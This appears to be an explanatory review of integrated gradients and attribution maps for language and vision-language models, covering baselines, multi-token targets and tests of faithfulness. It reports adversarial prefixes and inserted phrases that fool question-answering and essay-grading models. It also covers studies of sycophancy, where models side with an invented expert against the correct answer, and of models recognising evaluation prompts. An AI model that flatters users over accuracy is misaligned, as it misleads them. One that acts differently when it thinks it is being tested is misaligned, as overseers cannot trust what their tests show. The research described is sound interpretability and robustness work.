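For ordinary integrated gradients, Rahimi and colleagues used Captum's default baseline for generative models, which is probably also token 0. The integrated gradients scores predicted brain activity significantly less well than the plain gradient's norm or gradient times input. Because they report only one baseline, the result doesn't show whether the method or the baseline caused the weaker performance. Predicting brain activity also doesn't test faithfulness, and they don't propose it as a standalone measure of an explanation's quality.

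The remedy is to look up the chosen token's number, set it explicitly and convert the baseline back into text before computing any scores.

### Larger units and ordinary text as a baseline

Users can sometimes avoid a blank baseline by comparing the prompt with another ordinary prompt. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes tools for this. Its example is the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include", which a model continues with "playing golf, hiking, and cooking."

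The user marks the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun as units and gives each a plausible alternative, such as "Seattle" for "Palm Coast" or "doctor" for "lawyer". A unit can also be a phrase or a whole sentence. It makes sense to replace the whole city name because changing "Palm" alone would create a city that probably doesn't exist. The user can also group the city with the state, since "Seattle, FL" would be odd. Another option is to draw the alternatives from a list of common names.

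These options are for methods that change the text and rerun the model, such as Shapley values. Integrated gradients requires two texts with the same number of tokens, and "Palm Coast" and "Seattle" may have different numbers. For gradient-based methods, Captum's tools return a score for each token, and the user can add up the scores.

Methods that rerun the model can also leave a unit out entirely. Miglani and colleagues placed four labelled film reviews before a new review that praised a film, and used the prompt without those four examples as the baseline. All four got negative scores for the answer "Positive". The largest reduction, −0.28, came from the only example with a positive label. Both prompts are ordinary text, so the model doesn't have to process a row of unfamiliar tokens. The scores still depend on the baseline, because they measure the effect of adding examples to a prompt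 that had none.

### Answers of several tokens

A generative model's answer may be a word split into several tokens or a whole sentence, and the user has to reduce it to a single target. The simplest option is to explain only the first token, as Rahimi and colleagues did. They used the logit of the first token of the next word in the story. With Llama 2 and Phi-2, this token was sometimes an empty string caused by a leading space, so they used the second token instead to avoid explaining the prediction of a space.

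The first piece can also begin a different word. Suppose a tokeniser splits the painkiller "paracetamol" into "par" and "acetamol", and the antidepressant "paroxetine" into "par" and "oxetine". A map for "par" shows what made either name likely. If the prompt mentions a patient's depression, the word "depression" could get a positive score even though it makes "paracetamol" less likely.

The log-probability of the complete answer avoids this. For an answer with pieces y₁, y₂ and so on, it is the sum

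$$\log P(y\mid x)=\sum_j \log p(y_j\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

Miglani and colleagues use this as Captum's target when the user supplies an answer. Suppose the model, after the prompt, gives "par" a probability of 0.6 and then "acetamol" a probability of 0.9. On the baseline, these probabilities are 0.01 and 0.3. The first piece contributes ln(0.6/0.01) = 4.09 to the total score and the second ln(0.9/0.3) = 1.10. A map for "par" alone would leave out the 1.10 from "acetamol", the piece that distinguishes the two drugs. If the first piece of a name already determines the rest of the name, the second piece would contribute almost nothing, and a map for the first piece would be enough.

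Summing over a long answer can hide effects. In the example about Dave, Miglani and colleagues give separate Shapley values for each interest:

| Unit | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.10 |

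The last column is not in their table. "Palm Coast" has the strongest effect on golfing and on hiking, but its sum is the closest to zero of the five units. In a map for the combined answer, the occupation would stand out and the city would look irrelevant. A user who wants to know what the model associates with Florida should therefore choose golfing as the target, or keep the maps separate. Rare words can also dominate a sum, because their log-probability has more room to rise than that of a predictable word such as "and".

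Contrasting an answer with an alternative makes the question more specific. The target is then the logit of one token minus the logit of another, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose that "capital" adds 2 to the logits of "Paris" and "London", and "France" adds 3 to the logits of "Paris" and "Lyon". If these effects simply add up, integrated gradients gives the following scores for "The capital of France is":

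| Target | Score of "capital" | Score of "France" |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 3 |
| Paris minus London | 0 | 3 |
| Paris minus Lyon | 2 | 0 |

The model answers Paris rather than London because of "France", and rather than Lyon because of "capital". Evidence that supports both answers equally cancels out. This is useful when the prompt tells the model to choose between two answers, because that instruction raises the scores of both.

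*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) studies which parts of a prompt make a model treat it as a test. Two Phi-3 models had to answer "Evaluation" or "Deployment", and the target was the difference between the logits of the two answers. The researchers used 50 integration steps and set the gradients for their own instructions to zero, so only the tokens of the prompt under study received scores. If the instructions were also interpolated along the path, the remaining scores do not add up to the change in the target.

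A contrast doesn't remove the baseline's influence. If the model favours "Evaluation" by 2.0 on the baseline and by 2.5 on the real prompt, the scores account for only the increase of 0.5.

### When the answer depends on the model's own text

Suppose a model solves a word problem by writing out its reasoning, which ends with "so Tom has 12 apples", and then answers "12". The reasoning is then part of the input, and may be enough to predict the answer without the prompt. If the probability of "12" is 0.98 with the real prompt and 0.95 with a blank prompt followed by the same reasoning, the prompt's scores for the log-probability of "12" add up to only ln(0.98/0.95) ≈ 0.03.

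This is correct for the last step, but the numbers in the reasoning came from the prompt. Gradients can't capture that connection because the model selects each token it writes from a list. A slight change to the prompt's embeddings either leaves the selected token unchanged or swaps it for another, so there is no slope to measure.

Walker and Ewetz reconstruct the connection with an attribution graph. They mostly work with sentences to save computation, and the procedure is:

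1. For each sentence that the model wrote, score every earlier sentence, whether it comes from the prompt or from the model.
2. Set negative scores to zero and divide the others by their sum, so that each written sentence distributes a total of 1 over the earlier sentences.
3. Pass the shares back through the written sentences until they reach the prompt.

If A is the matrix of shares, with one row for each sentence, the total influence along all routes is

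$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

Here I is the identity matrix. Suppose 0.1 of the answer's attribution goes to prompt sentence P, 0.2 to prompt sentence Q and 0.7 to a reasoning sentence. Of the reasoning sentence's own attribution, 0.9 goes to P and 0.1 to Q. Over the whole graph, P's total is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73, and Q's is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27. Direct attribution, which counts only the links from the prompt to the answer, would rank Q above P.

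Walker and Ewetz compared the graph with direct attribution for five base methods, which supply the scores in step 1. They used two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 3 models. They ran integrated gradients with 20 steps and the end-of-sequence baseline. The table gives averages over the four models for arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added.

| Base method | Coverage, direct | Coverage, graph | Removal, direct | Removal, graph |
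|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Attention times integrated gradients | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Context length probing | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| ReAGent | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Replacing sentences | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The removal columns summarise how probable the original output remains as the highest-scored sentences are removed, and lower values are better. The last three methods change sentences and rerun the model. Context length probing measures the change in the whole next-token distribution, and ReAGent fills the gaps with text predicted by another model.

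On the removal measures, the graph did better in all 80 comparisons in Walker and Ewetz's main tables, which also cover question answering and repeating facts. The improvement depends heavily on the base method. On the arithmetic problems, the graph lowered the removal score by 21 to 26 per cent for sentence replacement, but by only 4 to 11 per cent for integrated gradients. Even with the graph, integrated gradients did worse on average than sentence replacement without it. Sentence replacement may have had an advantage, because it and the test both remove sentences by inserting end-of-sequence tokens.

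Coverage is weaker evidence. It is the fraction of the problem's real sentences that receive between half and one and a half times an equal share of the total score. With three real sentences and three irrelevant ones, the permitted range is from 1/6 to 1/2. A map that scores all six sentences equally gives each 1/6 and so gets perfect coverage, although it doesn't distinguish the real sentences from the irrelevant ones. The graph may therefore improve coverage simply by spreading the scores more evenly. Walker and Ewetz report that coverage improved by an average of 40 per cent, but most of this comes from ReAGent and replacing sentences. With integrated gradients, coverage improved on two models and fell slightly on the other two.

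The graph also depends on how influence combines. Suppose the reasoning sentence "Tom has 12 apples" takes the name from one prompt sentence and the number from another. If the answer uses only the number, the graph still gives credit to the sentence that supplied the name. Normalising the scores also hides their strength, because two negligible positive scores of 0.01 become shares of 0.5 each. Walker and Ewetz acknowledge that negative scores can be informative, but found that the results were substantially worse without these restrictions. They present the graph as a structured abstraction, not as a direct account of the model's internal computation.

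### Integrated gradients on written reasoning

*Is Reasoning Always Useful?* (2026) also applies integrated gradients to the reasoning that models write before matching images and text. The researchers replay the saved reasoning and move only its tokens from a padding baseline to their real embeddings, in 16 steps. The image and the prompt stay fixed, so the scores divide up the difference this reasoning makes compared with padding. The researchers caution that the scores don't establish that changing a token would change the match, and they add a controlled intervention.

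Tokens in a long reasoning trace have to be grouped into larger segments before a person can read the attributions. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* adds up the absolute scores in each segment and divides the sum by the square root of the segment's length, to avoid favouring long segments. This removes only part of the bias. If every token has an absolute score of 0.01, a segment of 25 tokens gets 0.25/5 = 0.05 and one of 100 tokens gets 1/10 = 0.10. Dividing by the length would give both the same score, but it would also dilute the score of a segment with one decisive token among many fillers. The paper uses absolute scores because tokens with negative scores may belong to a wrong attempt that helped the model find the right solution.

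Integrated gradients may not be worth the extra computation for models that generate text. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) uses attribution to pick out a core set of reasoning steps, and a smaller core is better. The paper measures the core as a percentage of the "sufficient prefix", the opening part of the reasoning that is enough for the answer. In one setting, the core made up 26.1 per cent of this prefix with integrated gradients, 27.8 with the plain gradient and 29.2 with gradient times input, with standard deviations of about 14 percentage points. The paper calls the improvement small and the extra computation substantial. However, it used the average of all the tokens in the reasoning as the baseline and only five integration steps, so a more accurate computation might do better.

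Researchers can also measure these links without gradients. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) divide the reasoning into units and estimate how much each one affects the log-probability of later units. The method needs no access to the model's internals, and the number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of units. To test faithfulness, they altered the text and measured how the output changed, using five datasets and four reasoning models. By this measure, the method's scores were more faithful than those of the alternatives they tested.

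*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares integrated gradients scores with the measured effects of removing tokens, on Gemma-4-E4B-it and a Qwen3-based version of DeepSeek-R1. When the researchers included every token, for ten randomly chosen responses from each model, the correlation between scores and effects was lower than in their main analysis. They suspect that most tokens have scores so close to zero that noise determines their order. If so, the difference between a very high score and a low one is more reliable than the ranking of the many tokens in between.

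## Attribution maps checked against behaviour

Attribution scores can suggest a hypothesis about how a model behaves, but they can't establish it on their own. A developer can test the hypothesis by changing the input. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues did this in *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) with three question-answering systems, which worked from photographs, tables and passages of text.

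### Questions about photographs

The first system received a photograph and a question, and chose among the 3,000 most frequent answers in its training data. It processed the question with an LSTM and was 61.1 per cent accurate. The attribution target was the probability of the chosen answer. The baseline replaced the question with padding but kept the photograph, so the scores divide up the change in that probability when the question is added to the photograph.

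When asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", the system correctly answered "very", and only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high attribution scores. Mudrakarta and colleagues then changed words with low scores. The system still answered "very" when asked "how spherical are the white bricks on either side of the building", and even when asked how fast the bricks were speaking. Across many questions, the highest scores mostly went to generic words such as "what", "how" and "there", while informative nouns often scored close to zero.

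The researchers tested this more widely by replacing the subjects of questions with nouns that consistently received low attributions, such as "childhood" and "tweet". The system kept the same answer for 75.6 per cent of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

They also counted how often each word had the top score in a question, then deleted every word from the questions except those that most often came top. With "color" as the only word left, the system kept more than half of its original accuracy. With no question at all, it kept 44.3 per cent of its original accuracy, or about 27 per cent of answers correct. Most of the result therefore comes from the photograph, and the word "color" accounts only for the rise above 44.3 per cent. The test includes no other single word for comparison.

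The maps also cover only some of the questions, because Mudrakarta and colleagues left out those for which the system's top answer stayed the same when they emptied the question. They considered the scores uninformative there, which is reasonable if the answer's probability hardly changes. But an answer can stay on top while its probability rises from 0.3 to 0.9, and the scores would then sum to 0.6. The selection also removes the cases in which the photograph most clearly determines the answer, so the list of top-scored words comes only from questions whose wording changed the top answer.

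### Prefixes and their controls

If generic words largely determine the answer, adding some to a question should change the answer even when the question's meaning stays the same. Mudrakarta and colleagues wrote three prefixes from generic words that the maps marked as important, and three control prefixes from words that the maps did not mark as important.

| Prefix | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
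| None | | 61.1% |
| in not a lot of words | Attack | 35.5% |
| in not many words | Attack | 32.5% |
| what is the answer to | Attack | 31.7% |
| All three attacks combined | | 19.0% |
| answer this | Control | 55.7% |
| tell me | Control | 51.3% |
| answer this for me | Control | 49.8% |
| All three controls combined | | 46.9% |

The combined rows presumably count an answer as correct only if it stays correct with all three prefixes. Any unfamiliar opening lowers accuracy somewhat, but the controls lower it by 14 points and the attacks by 42, so most of the fall depends on which words the prefix contains. Length doesn't explain the difference, since "in not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words and differ by 17 points.

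The controls don't show that integrated gradients was needed to find these words. Someone who had read a few hundred questions might have guessed that "what" and "many" would be influential. Testing that would require prefixes built from the most frequent words, or from the top words of a simpler attribution method. The ranking also predicts only loosely how much damage a prefix does. The six words that most often had the top score were "color", "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how", and the prefix "in not a lot of words" contains none of them.

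The result is also an average over thousands of questions. It supports the claim that generic words strongly affect this system's answers, but it can't confirm the attribution map for any particular question. A word may affect the answer differently when someone adds it to the front of a question than when the question already contained it.

In *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, Halbe (2020) tried similar phrases on systems for VizWiz, a collection of photographs and spoken-style questions from blind people. Halbe took attribution scores from one model and attacked two others, so the experiment tests whether influential words carry over between models. Adding "in not many words" lowered the accuracy of one system, Pythia, from 53 to 42.3 per cent. "Answer this for me", a control in 2018 but used here as an attack, lowered it to 46.3 per cent. Without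 separate controls, it is hard to tell how much of either drop any added phrase would have caused.

Pythia also made a different kind of error. The strongest prefix raised the share of questions it called "unanswerable" from 58 to 97 per cent, which may be a sensible response to a strangely worded question. When Halbe substituted low-scored words that changed a question's meaning, the answer usually became "unanswerable", whereas the 2018 system had usually kept its answer. The earlier finding that a system overlooks such changes therefore didn't hold for a system trained on data with many unanswerable questions.

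### Tables and passages

The second system that Mudrakarta and colleagues tested turns a question about a table into a short program of four operations. Their baseline used an empty question but kept the table. For "which nation earned the most gold medals", the system chose the operation "first", which picks the top row. On the map for this choice, "gold" scored 0.98 and "most" scored −0.62, although "most" is the word that indicates a maximum. The answer was right only because the table ranked the nations by medals.

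This suggests that the system exploits the order of rows. In a test on altered tables, its accuracy fell from 33.5 to 23 per cent.

Mudrakarta and colleagues also attached phrases before or after the question. Four phrases with influential words, such as "in not many words" and "if its all the same", together reduced accuracy from 33.5 to 3.3 per cent. Two control phrases, "please answer" and "do you know", reduced it to 27.1 per cent. Four phrases have more chances to cause an error than two, but this explains little of the gap, because two of the first four together reduced accuracy to 5.6 per cent.

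The third system finds answers in a passage, and Mudrakarta and colleagues used the maps to predict which attacks on it would fail. The attacks were misleading sentences that other researchers had added to passages, and 508 of 1,000 fooled the system. Mudrakarta and colleagues expected a sentence to be less effective if it lacked a noun or adjective that scored highly in the question. Of the sentences that lacked such a word, 63 per cent failed, compared with 40 per cent of the rest.

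This is a prediction about behaviour, but it has another possible explanation. A sentence that omits a noun from the question resembles the question less, so it may be less distracting regardless of the noun's score. Comparing sentences that omit a high-scored noun with sentences that omit a low-scored noun would distinguish the two explanations.

### Essays graded by machine

*Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) applied integrated gradients to three models that grade school essays, one using BERT and two with older designs, SkipFlow and a memory network. The baseline was an all-zero input representing an empty essay, chosen because the grading rules would give an empty essay 0. But the rules don't determine what score a model gives an all-zero input, and two of the eight essay questions had scales that started at 1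 or 2.

The baseline also affects one of the main observations, that most of the score in the BERT-based model went to the special tokens marking the start and end of every essay. A baseline that kept those tokens would have given them exactly zero, so a second baseline would have been a useful check before concluding that the model relies on them.

The deletion tests support the maps more directly. When Singla and colleagues deleted a quarter of the words, starting with the lowest-scored, the BERT-based model kept at least 95 per cent of its original agreement with human graders. For the memory network, deleting 40 per cent of the words changed the grade by less than 1 per cent. When an earlier study deleted a similar number of words without using these scores, the same model's grades fell by 20 per cent. As a rough control, this suggests that the choice of words mattered.

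In another test, Singla and colleagues replaced the highest-scored and lowest-scored tenths of the words with similar words. The grades changed by an average of 9.8 per cent for SkipFlow, 2.4 per cent for the memory network and 3 per cent for the BERT-based model. These changes are smaller than might be expected if the top words determine the grade. But they chose substitutes with nearby embeddings, which a model may treat almost like the originals, and they replaced both groups at once, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the ranking.

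Singla and colleagues relied on attribution scores alone when they examined critics' complaint that grading software rewards obscure vocabulary. In nonsense essays, words such as "legerdemain" and "propinquity" had negative attributions, so they concluded that they had no evidence for the complaint. They could have tested it by replacing those words with common ones and grading the essays again. Their own search for short phrases that shift grades is a reason for caution about that conclusion, because many of the words it found were archaic or rare.

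That search used the gradient of the model's error, not attribution maps. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship", for instance, raised SkipFlow's grade for every essay on one question, by an average of half the scale. The researchers computed integrated gradients only afterwards, and the added words averaged about three times the score of words in a normal essay. As with planted shortcuts, they knew the words' effect on the output before they computed the map, so the high scores are evidence that the method can detect words with very large effects.

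### Steering a model with the tokens on a map

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, used attribution scores to change a model's behaviour. Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it generates text, without retraining it. Their method finds the vector as follows:

1. For each of 50 examples, take the log-probability of a preferred answer minus that of a worse answer as the target.
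2. Compute integrated gradients and select the three tokens with the most positive scores and the three with the most negative.
3. Replace each group with the baseline and record how the activations at the last token change in every layer.
4. Find the main direction of these changes across the examples, and subtract the direction for the negative group from that for the positive group.

To test whether the choice of tokens matters, the researchers repeated the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B with tokens chosen in other ways. The figures are accuracies on tests of truthfulness (TruthfulQA), toxicity (Toxigen) and faithfulness to a supplied text (FaithEval).

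| How the tokens were chosen | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.2 | 48.1 | 68.0 | 50.1 |
| At random | 38.5 | 52.7 | 67.3 | 52.8 |
| Plain gradient | 41.7 | 55.3 | 69.1 | 55.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 45.1 | 58.3 | 71.1 | 58.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.4 | 60.9 | 70.9 | 59.8 |

Random tokens account for 2.7 points of the 9.7-point average gain, so the steering procedure helps a little even without a map. Integrated gradients adds another 7 points, which is good evidence that its scores contain useful information about the two answers. Its lead over SmoothGrad is only 1.6 points, and SmoothGrad did slightly better on FaithEval. The same unsteered model scores 48.1 on Toxigen in this comparison and 51.2 in the paper's main results, and that 3.1-point difference is larger than integrated gradients' lead.

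The comparison leaves out gradient times input, so it can't show whether the gain over the plain gradient comes from averaging along the path or from multiplying by the difference from the baseline. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues used only five integration steps, far fewer than usual. They acknowledge that the choice of baseline can affect the result but don't compare baselines.

Successful steering doesn't show that the maps were faithful. The vector summarises 50 examples, so many individual maps could be wrong as long as their errors don't share a direction. The researchers also tuned the steering strength on separate questions and applied the vector at every layer and position, not only at the tokens the maps picked out. Steering could also fail even if the maps were faithful, because a single direction may not be able to correct the behaviour.

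One test came closer to measuring faithfulness. Removing the tokens with the most negative scores raised the model's preference for the better answer, and removing those with the most positive scores lowered it. This supports the signs of the largest scores, positive and negative, although the test didn't include removing random tokens for comparison.

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) makes a similar comparison for neurons, the individual units inside a model. On Llama 3.1 8B, edits to neurons chosen by integrated gradients and by another attribution method raised the refusal rate for hateful and criminal requests to between 82 and 95 per cent. The edited models refused at most 8 per cent of harmless requests. Edits to neurons chosen at random or by their average activation failed. The result supports the choice of neurons but does not directly show which words matter.

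### Flattery and hidden suggestions

Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, used attribution maps to investigate why language models give in to pressure from users. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with someone at the expense of accuracy. Their prompts combined a multiple-choice question with an invented expert's credentials and the expert's claim that a wrong answer was correct. They tested five models with about 8 billion parameters, because integrated gradients was too slow and used too much memory on larger ones.

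The expert's share of the attribution is the sum of the positive scores in the expert's text divided by the sum of the positive scores in that text and the question combined. In 29 of 30 combinations of model and prompt layout, this share was higher when the model agreed with the expert than when it answered correctly. Within the expert's text, the claim scored higher than the credentials.

The comparison between the two kinds of answer is flawed because the attribution target changes with the answer. Suppose the expert claims the answer is A and the correct answer is B. If the model agrees, the map shows attributions for the logit of A, which the claim supports. If the model resists, the map shows attributions for the logit of B. The expert's share could therefore differ even if the claim's effect on each logit were the same in both cases. Using the logit of A minus the logit of B as the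 target in both cases would remove this problem.

The finding about credentials is easier to check, by changing the expert's credentials while keeping the claim the same. Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues cite another study in which describing the user as an expert had a negligible effect on behaviour. This agrees with their maps. They also steered the models with a vector based on the five highest-scored tokens, which reduced sycophancy in all 30 combinations. In the best case, it fell from 96 to 25 per cent. An answer counts as sycophantic only if it matches the expert's, so the rate can also fall because the model picks a different wrong answer.

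*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* goes further in testing a hypothesis on the original model. Its prompts describe a personal dispute and ask whether the writer is in the wrong, and half add that the user thinks so. This suggestion lowered the accuracy of a DeepSeek model from 72.3 to 62.5 per cent and that of a Gemma 4 model from 76.2 to 72.6 per cent. Only four of 500 sampled Gemma responses mentioned the suggestion, so reading the model's reasoning would rarely have shown the suggestion's influence.

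The researchers kept each response fixed and trained a small module to edit the activations in a middle layer so that the next-token probabilities matched those under the other prompt. They then used integrated gradients to divide the improvement among the edits at each token. The baseline was no edits, which has a clear meaning because it is the model's ordinary computation. Many of the highest scores fell on the closing question and on fillers such as line breaks and indentation, where few people would have looked.

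These maps describe the trained module, which may work differently from the model. The researchers therefore removed the module and copied the model's own activations at those positions from one version of the prompt to the other. This reproduced 16.2 per cent of the suggestion's effect on Gemma's next-token probabilities and 19.3 per cent on DeepSeek's, about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as copying activations at the same number of random positions. The results support the hypothesis but leave more than 80 per cent of the effect unexplained.

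### From a map to a tested claim

These studies follow mostly the same procedure, though the question-answering and essay studies each used a single baseline. One of Halbe's examples illustrates the whole procedure. When the prefix "in not many words" was added to the question "what is the color of this fruit?", a system answered "1", and the attribution map highlighted "many".

1. State a hypothesis that could turn out to be false. Here, "many" makes the system answer with a number even when the question is about colour.
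2. Recompute the scores with other reasonable baselines, such as a different ordinary question of the same length. If "many" scores highly only with padding, the hypothesis starts with less support.
3. Change high-scored and low-scored words in separate tests. Replacing "many" should remove the numerical answers more often than replacing "not" or "words".
4. Compare the result with a matched control. "In not long words" has the same length, position and grammar, so it should produce fewer numbers. Each group also needs the same number of attempts.

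For a short question, a developer could replace each word in turn instead of using a map. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) explains that this becomes impractical for large numbers of components inside a model because each intervention needs its own run. It adds that gradients cover all the components together but can approximate the interventions' effects unreliably. A map can therefore help a developer decide which interventions to try first.

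In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) compared integrated gradients with a method that alters parts of the input, on models that navigate from images and instructions. For one model, 52 per cent of the top-scored pixels from integrated gradients lay in areas that people had marked as relevant, compared with 66 per cent for the other method. For another model, the figures were almost equal. These percentages measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, so they can't show which method is right when the two disagree.

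An intervention can also miss a word that the model uses. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) measures whether removing a piece of information changes the answer, and notes that information that only reinforces an answer the model would give anyway counts as having no influence. If removing a high-scored word has no effect, the map may be wrong, or another word may have taken that word's place. Removing both words can distinguish these cases. If the answer changes only when both are removed, each word was a substitute for the other.
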